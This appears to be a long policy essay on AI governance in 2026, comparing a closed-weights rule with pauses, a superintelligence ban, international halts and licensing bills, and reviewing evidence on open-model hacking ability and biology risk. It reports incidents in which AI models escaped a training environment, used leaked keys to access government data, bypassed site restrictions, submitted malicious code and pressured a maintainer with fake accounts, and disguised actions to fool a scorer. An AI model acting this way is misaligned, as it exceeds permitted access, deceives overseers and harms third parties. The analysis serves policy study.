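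TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September another internal research model got out of a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. An alarm went off within 15 minutes and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. The article mentions no damage from this escape, but it reports that OpenAI agents had used developer keys found online to get into Census Bureau data, and had bypassed restrictions on an Australian government health statistics site in June. The Australian authorities learned of the bypass only in September.

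OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until it could validate its fixes and do more adversarial testing. It also decided to restart the escaped model's training from scratch. By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it was training frontier models without live internet access and could halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A job also stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

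The September escape did less harm than the July one, but in one way it is more worrying, because the model still ran for hours even though the monitoring worked and a person responded promptly. In July, OpenAI had not switched on the monitoring.

Anthropic's models have also misbehaved. In July the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked no less often. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own assessment that month. Its newer models attacked less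 in the same scenario but remarked more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how they would behave if they believed the situation was real.

A ban on publishing weights would have prevented none of this. But the British case also counts against a simple version of the argument, because a government was running the test. If the models themselves are dangerous, moving them from a company to a public agency does not remove the danger.

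### Competition and the lack of a mandate

Part of the argument from competition is that a firm would not bear the full cost of a disaster it caused. Suppose, with invented figures, that skipping a month of safety checks earns a firm an extra $500 million but adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that costs the world $50 trillion. The expected cost to the world is $5 billion. But a firm worth $1 trillion cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $100 million, and it still expects to gain by skipping the checks. If its rivals are about to release a better model, it has even more reason to skip them.

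*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Senator Bernie Sanders's office, lists promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if a model outpaced their safeguards. Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, think none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to keep its promise.

The statement was too harsh on OpenAI even when it came out on 3 September, since the company had already paused some training in August. Later in September it also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at its tasks, and OpenAI was worried about unauthorised behaviour.

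Still, all of this happened after embarrassing incidents, and OpenAI wanted other labs to join it. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Sam Altman discussed a joint voluntary pause with rival labs at a staff meeting in September, though agreement looked difficult. A chief executive who could slow down without losing anything would have less need to ask competitors to do the same. When several of the labs publicly agreed that a slowdown was needed, their customers sued them.

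Even a perfectly careful company would face the objection that nobody chose it. In the statement announcing the bill, Sanders argued that people everywhere should decide humanity's future, not "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". If a company builds a system that might be beyond anyone's control, people who have never bought its products bear the risk.

This objection seems right about the most consequential decisions, but it is weaker against private development as such. Airlines risk other people's lives, and most people accept this because elected governments set the safety rules. A legislature could likewise decide which risks AI companies may take and leave development to them. The objection also applies to Firm B, whose decision to publish a dangerous model would be just as unilateral as Firm A's decision to train one.

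### A pause, a treaty or public ownership

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill would permanently prohibit anyone from building or deploying superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to enforce the ban.

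The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The pause would end once the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules (Stan 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). After that, companies could build or sell advanced AI below superintelligence only with a charter from the department.

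*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an outline its sponsors released on 3 September, makes no distinction between open and closed models, so Firm A and Firm B would have to stop at the same time. Violators could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which usually means forced dissolution.

Defining superintelligence is the hard part. The outline defined it as a system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. On the day the outline came out, OpenAI released Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. The ban might therefore have covered a product already on sale. The version introduced in September covers only systems that beat humans in most domains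 or can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. This definition is narrower, but somebody would still have to choose the domains and the tests.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, writes that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules.

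The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has worked on how a halt could cover other countries too. Its *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes the tools governments would need. In a draft international agreement published later that year, MIRI proposed that the United States and China lead a coalition to cap the scale of training, with inspectors tracking AI chips and checking what they are used for. The agreement would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer, since better methods let developers do more with fewer chips. MIRI acknowledged that the political will did not yet exist.

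*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), which Aaron Scher of MIRI co-wrote, examines a less drastic version, a law under which a developer would need the government's approval before training a model, again before selling hosted access and again before publishing the weights. Mark and Scher compare this to the two-step licensing of nuclear reactors. Unlike a closed-only rule, such a law would let officials intervene before a dangerous model existed.

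Others would let development continue under public control. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed that a single international institution develop advanced AI and that its member states prohibit everyone else from doing so. If the important countries joined, this would end the commercial race and give the project a broader mandate. The Soviet Union rejected a 1946 US proposal for international ownership of dangerous nuclear activities.

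Sanders has also proposed public ownership at home. His June 2026 bill would give the public a 50% stake in the largest American AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund, according to his office in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. That would spread the profits and might give the public a say in decisions. But the companies would still compete with one another, and the government would own half of any reckless company it was supposed to restrain.

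### What the companies' leaders propose

The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI accept much of the critics' account of the problem but want private firms to keep building frontier models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the labs, and would let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

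This goes further than the pre-release tests he asked for in July, because it covers models the company uses only internally. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that the White House adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". The worry is fair for any rule that leading firms help write, though a power to block training would mainly restrict those same firms.

OpenAI had already written in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November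 2026) that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

They suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic argued that it is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. He also expected it to lead labs to use more reinforcement learning. That would be unfortunate, since OpenAI traced part of the July behaviour to reinforcement learning that had rewarded cheating.

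| Proposal | May private firms train frontier models? | Who could stop a dangerous training run? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-only rule | Yes | The firm itself |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Not during the pause, then only with a charter | A federal department |
| MIRI's international halt | Not above the agreed limits | Governments that join |
| Amodei's plan | Yes | The government |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Yes, up to the current limit | Labs that agree to the limits |

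### China, state power and inspection

A common objection to a halt is that other countries would continue. By the British estimate from July, the leading open models, most of them Chinese, were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, so the United States could lose its lead if it alone paused for a year. Chinese progress might slow too, because Chinese labs would have no new American models to copy, but that is too uncertain to rely on.

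Sanders replies that the United States and China would have to cooperate, as Reagan and Gorbachev did on nuclear weapons. At their summit in September, the two governments agreed on an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). These measures fall far short of a treaty with inspectors.

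The strength of this objection depends on what one fears. If the main danger is a hostile government with better AI, falling behind would be a disaster. If nobody can control the most advanced systems, building them first brings little benefit, but it would still be dangerous for someone else to build them. So a unilateral halt makes sense only if it makes an international one more likely, or if American labs are much more likely than Chinese ones to lose control.

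Public development would also concentrate power. A government that already runs the army and the police would also control the most capable AI, and no independent company could refuse its orders, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon in February. A multinational body would reduce any one government's control, but it might be slow, and its members could secretly run their own projects. State projects also race. The Manhattan Project had strong reasons to hurry even though it wasn't competing for customers.

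The more practical reply is that governments can inspect closed firms without taking them over. The July investigation is an encouraging example. The METR and Redwood investigators took no payment, and OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But they had six days on the premises, their remit excluded OpenAI's planned remedies, and the company could redact non-public information from their account. They also came after the attack, at OpenAI's invitation.

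Records may also be unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale and to fool an automated scorer, not people. METR wants companies to log such misbehaviour systematically and open the worst cases to deeper investigation, as The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

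An inspector with a legal right of entry could do better. If one had been at OpenAI in June with the power to demand monitoring of internal tests, the attack on Hugging Face might well have failed. The inspector would also have to make sure that the off switch worked, which OpenAI had apparently not done by September. OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Inspection therefore seems good enough for failures like those of 2026, which people noticed and stopped, but it offers much less reassurance about a first failure that nobody can stop.

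### Whether a closed-only rule is better than no rule

People who support a halt because they fear loss of control should probably accept a closed-only rule if the legislature will not consider a halt. OpenAI could quarantine the model behind the July attack because it held all the copies. Had the weights been public, anyone could have run the same model with even fewer safeguards. A later halt would also be easier to enforce if a few companies held the frontier models, because a treaty that limits training does little about a dangerous model that thousands of people already have.

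However, the rule would give the licensed companies a protected market, and they could spend some of the profits on opposing the halt. Officials might think they had dealt with the problem. Independent researchers would lose the chance to study frontier weights for the behaviour that led to the escapes. Someone who objects mainly to private power could reasonably prefer no rule to one that would give a handful of companies a new legal privilege.

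The effect of a closed-only rule on competition is harder to predict. Open models that follow a few months behind give the leading labs a reason to hurry, and the rule would remove American open models. But the leading labs would still be racing each other and the Chinese labs, so they might not slow down much.

A legislature willing to pass a closed-only rule might also let officials block a training run. To someone who fears what happens inside the labs, that power matters more than the ban on publication. If they had to choose, they should prefer Amodei's plan to the closed-only rule, even though Amodei opposes banning open models.

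## How much more dangerous a published model is than a hosted one

A closed-only rule is justified only if people can do noticeably more harm with a model's weights than with hosted access to the same model. Both sides accept that some people will misuse published and hosted models alike. They disagree about the marginal risk, which is the harm that a release adds to what people could already do.

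That definition leaves open what "already" includes, and the answer changes a good deal depending on what one puts in.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to break into hospital networks. With web search and ordinary hacking tools, 2% of them succeed. With the best existing open model, 6% do. A new frontier model with no working safeguards would raise the rate to 10%, so if its developer published the weights, there would be 100 successful attacks a year.

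If the developer hosted the model instead, its safeguards would stop some attackers, who would go back to the older open model. The rest would get the full benefit of the new one.

| What attackers have if nobody publishes the new model | Successful attacks a year | Attacks added by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Web search and ordinary tools | 20 | 80 |
| The above and an older open model | 60 | 40 |
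| All of the above and hosted access, with safeguards that stop 70% of attackers | 72 | 28 |
| All of the above and hosted access, with safeguards that stop 10% of attackers | 96 | 4 |

For instance, suppose the safeguards stop 70% of 1,000 attackers. Of the 300 who get through, 30 succeed. The other 700 use the older model, and 42 of them succeed.

Someone can make open release look reckless by comparing it with web search, which gives 80 extra attacks, or harmless by assuming that hosted safeguards barely work, which gives four. A closed-only rule lets firms sell hosted access, so the right comparison for that rule includes a hosted model. The result then depends mostly on how well the hosted safeguards work.

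The number of extra attacks also depends on how long the difference lasts. If another developer will publish an equally capable model five months later anyway, publishing this one adds 28 attacks a year for only five months, or about 12 in total.

Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next one. If open models had gone from a 2% success rate to 10% in eight equal steps, each release would have added ten attacks a year. Each developer could truthfully have called its own contribution small, though the eight releases together would have added 80 attacks a year.

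The example leaves out the hospitals, which could use the same model to find their own weaknesses. If doing so with the published weights cut the attackers' success rate from 10% to 7%, there would be 70 successful attacks, slightly fewer than the 72 with good hosted safeguards. This assumes that hosted access would not have helped the hospitals just as much.

### How far open models trail

The most careful public estimate of the lag is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in July 2026. The institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that usually require ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier.

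The testers also used "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers. A full attack on it takes 32 steps, and AISI thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It considers the results from simulated networks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them than short tasks.

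Newer figures are similar. Using an index from the research group Epoch AI, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3, a later Z.ai model, level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reports tests on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November, matched Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had stayed about the same.

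A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. When AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested the earlier Kimi K3 in July, it reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. CAISI (2026) also reports results on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. The most serious way to exploit such a flaw is to run code of the attacker's choosing on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 did this for none of the flaws, while the best closed models did it for 20 on average.

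The security company Irregular thinks the remaining gap between Kimi K3 and the strongest closed models is more about reliability over long operations than knowledge. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that those closed models still turn technical skill into sustained success much more often. But Kimi K3 has solved some of an Irregular test suite on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero as of the end of 2025.

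| Evaluator | Open model | What was tested | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Various, January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Index of hacking ability | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Attacks on better-defended simulated networks | About 5 months, counting to the release of the weights |

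The lag has been fairly steady since the summer, but the models anyone can download have quickly become more capable. In April 2026 Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was so capable at hacking that it shared the model only with a small group of defenders. About seven months later, an open model matched Mythos Preview's successor on some tests. The best closed models have also improved. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten the hardest simulated network that AISI had built.

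These comparisons are a weaker guide to marginal risk than they seem, because CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to see what the models could do. That is the right way to measure ability, but ordinary customers get the models with those safeguards on. An attacker may well be choosing between a stronger hosted model that often refuses and a weaker open one that rarely does, and the open model could be more useful to them even though it is half a year behind.

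How often hosted models refuse therefore matters, and it varies with the task. The research organisation RAND once gave people AI help with a set of hacking challenges and found no statistically significant benefit. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a later test, which gave the same challenges to Anthropic's hosted coding agent with simple prompts that contained no real security knowledge. The agent solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. Such challenges are a normal training exercise, so a hosted model has little reason to refuse them. The result shows that hosting a model does not entirely keep novices from using its hacking skills, but it does not show how often the developer would stop an attack on a real hospital.

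There seems to be no equivalent public estimate of the lag for biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its hacking tests. The nearest substitutes are measures of general ability. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data that put open models four to eight months behind, and in April CAISI found the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. The AISI report also found that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment failed. If biology follows the general pattern, open models either have these abilities already or soon will, unless their developers deliberately leave them out.

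### How well safeguards survive release

AISI's testers were hardly hindered by the open models' safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but its refusals did not hold.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of the 30 requests CAISI sent with an openly malicious purpose. It never refused any of ten tasks that involved building an attack on a known flaw, which CAISI presented without saying that the purpose was malicious. On sensitive biological questions, the model was more cautious than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but it answered more often and in more detail than the American ones.

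CAISI tested GLM-5.2 as Z.ai shipped it, with its refusals in place. People who want an open model without refusals may not have to remove them themselves. According to the Centre for Future Generations, Hugging Face already hosts thousands of copies of advanced models with the safeguards deliberately removed, including hundreds of versions of OpenAI's GPT-OSS. A trained refusal in an open model may still stop a casual or impulsive user, but it would be unwise to rely on it for much else.

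OpenAI expected this, so before publishing GPT-OSS, its researchers acted as a technically skilled, well-funded attacker and trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that even after this training, GPT-OSS did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "high" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open models, it may have added slightly to what people could do in biology, but it did not advance the frontier by much. OpenAI released GPT-OSS partly because of these results.

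This is a better test than most open models get, because it measures the danger after a determined user has altered the model. The Centre for Future Generations objects that comparing a model with existing ones sets a standard that keeps changing, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. The reassuring result is also out of date, because it applied to a model from August 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is far better at hacking than any model in that comparison.

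A developer can also try to publish a model that never learned the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering out documents related to biological threats and then training models from scratch. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They kept their unrelated abilities. More importantly, they still lacked the filtered knowledge after further training on as many as 300 million tokens (roughly, word fragments) of the missing material. They resisted this training more than ten times as well as models treated with earlier methods for removing knowledge after training.

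The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone gave it to them. This is a serious limit, because modern models usually work with search tools and documents. Filtering still raises the skill an attacker needs, since he has to find the right information himself. It is unknown whether the method works as well in a model hundreds of times larger.

Filtering also forces a developer to withhold the same knowledge from everybody, including virologists who have good reasons to want it. Modular training tries to avoid this by teaching a sensitive subject to a separate part of the model. The developer could then publish the model without that part and offer the complete version to approved users.

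In July Anthropic cited its recent work on this with AE Studio but gave no results. An earlier paper by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov and colleagues, 2025), indicates what the approach might achieve. The researchers concentrated a small model's knowledge of biology in a set of weights they could delete. Restoring the knowledge then took seven times as much further training as it did after an older method of removing it. That is encouraging, although seven times as much training may still not be much.

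All this research suits biology better than hacking, because programmers need much of what attackers know. So the most promising way to make open models safer helps least with hacking, where the measured danger has grown fastest.

### What attackers used in 2026

Since September 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in attacks made with AI agents. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), by three NCSC officials, describes attackers using software that security professionals wrote to test their own defences. This software directs an AI model through an attack, and the attackers combine it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Johnson, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). The resellers sell access to hosted models without the developers' permission.

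A supporter of a closed-only rule can point out that attackers use open models. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a hacker conference in November that older open models work well enough for many attackers and have safeguards that are easy to overcome. Johnson gives the Chinese model DeepSeek as an example. A developer that discovers a resold account can at least close it, but it can't shut down a downloaded copy.

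An opponent can point out that the same sentence also describes attackers getting what they needed from closed models, despite the monitoring that is supposed to make those models safer. If open frontier models disappeared, some attackers would presumably go to the resellers, and the trade would grow. The value of the rule depends partly on how far better screening of customers could prevent this.

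Price probably explains some of the attackers' choices. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A mediocre model at a seventieth of the price is good value for somebody who attacks thousands of organisations and needs only a few to be careless. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (July 2026) had already described underground markets for jailbroken and custom models.

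The NCSC's finding cannot settle the dispute because it doesn't include the share of attacks that used open models. A share of nine in ten would support the closed-only rule much more than one in ten would. Closed developers' records are skewed because each developer sees only the misuse of its own models, as Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out. Careful attackers may also choose open models to avoid being watched, so counting the cases that closed developers report would make open models look safer than they are.

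It is also unclear how much the attacks needed recent models of either kind. The officials wrote that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new and that good security practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks. Martin (2026) adds in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the tools did nothing a typical attacker couldn't do, though they were faster, cheaper and more thorough. Loui described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker only named the target and asked for a way in. The agent found and exploited a common type of database flaw within 90 minutes.

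That should worry the organisation in Argentina, but it is weak evidence for prohibiting the next frontier release. A law passed tomorrow would not remove the DeepSeek models that people already have, and those seem to be good enough for attacks like this one. Lawfare similarly calls existing open models extremely useful for organising several kinds of hacking. The autumn's attacks mostly show what attackers can do with models that are already out. To be justified, a rule against new releases would have to prevent something worse, such as large numbers of criminals finding previously unknown flaws. Closed models have been able to find such flaws since April, and open ones may soon be able to.

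### Defence against hacking

Amodei rejected the open letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely.

Defenders of computer systems had considerable success in 2026. UK government departments spent a month using frontier AI models to look for weaknesses in their own systems. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* reports that using the models cost £13,000 across nine organisations. The models traced flaws from one service to another, which ordinary scanners cannot do. The departments fixed every critical weakness and found no sign that anyone had exploited one.

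Software companies have also been repairing flaws at a record rate. The Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand in October, according to the NCSC's chief executive in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Each fix protects everyone who installs it, while the attacker has to look for another flaw, so in the long run this could favour defenders. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does great damage but clears the undergrowth.

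But systems remain vulnerable until the fix arrives. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term, since defenders cannot yet use it as freely (Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker's agent can try something reckless and fail a hundred times with little consequence, whereas a hospital that lets an agent change its systems might shut down its own wards. Even ordinary patching can disrupt systems. Johnson reports that officials in Washington have been dealing with outages that seem to result partly from the rush to patch flaws discovered by AI.

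Giving many people access to AI that can hack probably does less harm the later it happens, provided defenders use the time to prepare. This is a reason to publish a model some time after hosted access begins, as in a staged release, rather than publish it immediately or ban publication permanently. AISI likewise treats the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare, but a lag of four to seven months is short for a hospital that takes a year to replace an old system.

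This doesn't show that defenders need the weights. Most of the repairs probably came from people with hosted access, and the first users of Mythos Preview had only hosted access. The best evidence that defenders do need weights is still the Hugging Face break-in, when hosted models refused to help the victim and an open model, GLM, did. But GLM was months behind the frontier at the time, so the incident supports having some capable open model available. It would support publishing the newest weights only if GLM had been too weak for the job.

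### Defence against biological attack

Amodei fears that an attacker who used a capable model and widely available materials to make a pandemic weapon could move much faster than any defence. His example of a defence is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid for Covid vaccines. Companies had vaccines ready within a year of receiving the virus's genetic sequence, but vaccinating most of the world took much longer, and millions of people died in the meantime.

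If he is right about the speeds, giving everyone the same model does not put defenders on an equal footing with attackers. An attacker might mainly lack knowledge, which a model can supply. A vaccine programme already has plenty of experts and spends most of its time on trials, factories and delivery, which a model can speed up only somewhat. Vaccine designers might also get what they need from hosted access, since they are few, easy to identify and mostly employed by institutions.

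The open letter's argument that open release helps defenders is much weaker in biology than in computing. Thousands of strangers can look for flaws in Linux and send in repairs the same day, but they cannot make people immune to smallpox in the same way.

However, Amodei's argument depends heavily on his premise about materials. If making a pandemic virus takes custom DNA, specialised equipment and hands-on skill, then knowledge is only one of several obstacles, and governments can strengthen the others. For example, they could require stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders, as the Centre for Future Generations wants.

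RAND's two hacking experiments suggest why this is hard to know. Models gave people little measurable help, but easily solved the same problems when working alone as agents. An agent can carry out a whole cyberattack because the attack happens inside computers. In biology a person still has to handle the materials, so a model's excellent answers may not improve a novice's abilities to the same degree. That is somewhat reassuring, but less so given AISI's finding that models are better than experts at troubleshooting experiments, which is where novices get stuck.

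A small chance of a pandemic could still outweigh the harm from many hacked companies. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that publishing a model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that kills 20 million people. The expected loss is 2,000 lives, and releasing a later version could not undo the decision. If the chance is instead 1 in 100 million, the expected loss is a fifth of one life, and the model's benefits to ordinary medicine would easily exceed it. Nobody has the data to distinguish between these two probabilities.

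### What is measured and what is assumed

Several of the quantities in the hospital example can now be roughly estimated from real tests of hacking. Two governments and at least two private groups have measured how well open models attack test systems, and their results broadly agree. They have also shown that the safeguards in recent open models do little to stop such attacks. But most of the test networks had nobody defending them, so the success rate against a real hospital is still a guess.

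The example's result depended most on the share of attackers that hosted safeguards stop, and there is no good public figure for that share. A developer can count the accounts it bans, but it can't count the people who got through unnoticed or know whether those it banned switched to another model. An evaluator could narrow the estimate by giving the same attack task to a hosted model exactly as customers get it, including through a reseller, and to an open model that somebody has already altered. Investigators could also record which model an attacker used whenever they can find out, which would help estimate the percentage of attackers using each of the alternatives that the NCSC joins with "or".

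In biology, researchers have measured what models know and how readily they answer. They mostly have to assume how much a model helps a real person in a laboratory, how many people would try to misuse it, and whether controls on materials would stop them. Given what is at stake, a legislator could reasonably restrict a model on those assumptions, but should know that biology is where the case for restricting publication is most urgent and also where it has the least evidence.

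## How a licence would be granted, refused and withdrawn

When there is little evidence about a model, the result of a safety review can depend mostly on procedure. A poorly understood model stays off the market if the developer has to prove it is safe, but goes on sale if the government has to prove it is dangerous. A licensing law has to settle who bears this burden of proof and, among other things, which models need a licence, who tests them and what happens if the regulator is late.

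The US government already holds back some models without such a law. In June 2026, it restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 (ARI, *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*). Five Democratic senators complained in August that this oversight was unpredictable and its standards opaque (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Under a statute, a developer would at least know what to submit and where to appeal.

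### The proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that Congress had by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Only the MONITOR Act is a licensing law in the full sense, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November, followed by a discussion draft. That act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test each model before the company used it internally or released it. Each model would have to meet government standards.

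The FRONTIER Act relies more on private verifiers and has no binding federal safety standards. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July as H.R. 9925. Trahan revised it in November, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor of the new version. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision added a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more powerful successor by itself.

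Two other proposals are less developed. In September, senators were debating whether to let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models. The draft seems to be the bill by Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar that Hashim and Irwin, in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026), thought was a long way from a deal. The other proposal is Anthropic's draft, the sixth text, which leaked in October.

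| Text | Who checks | Who could stop a model | State AI safety laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | The government, by withholding approval | Stronger ones survive |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary, if release seems unacceptably dangerous | Stronger ones survive |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Independent verifiers | The Commerce Secretary, for an imminent catastrophic risk | Mostly overridden |
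| FRONTIER Act, November | Independent verifiers | The government | Stronger ones survive |
| Senate draft, September | The developer supplies proof on request | The government | Overridden |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A judge in Washington, for an imminent catastrophic risk | Some overridden |

Hashim and colleagues mention no separate rule for open weights in any of the three bills, but a law can treat Firm A and Firm B differently without one. The July text of the FRONTIER Act is detailed enough to work out how it would treat each firm, though some of its provisions have since changed.

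### Which models and companies the law covers

The July text from the US House of Representatives defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who trains one is a frontier developer, but most duties depend on the company's size over the previous three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

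A revenue test meant to spare startups also spares a well-funded open developer, whatever its model can do. Suppose Firm A has earned $8 billion and spent $12 billion. It must publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit, register with the government and hire an independent verifier. Firm B has spent $2 billion on an equally capable model but has earned only $40 million, because it gives the model away. It counts as a frontier developer but not a large one, so it only has to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents.

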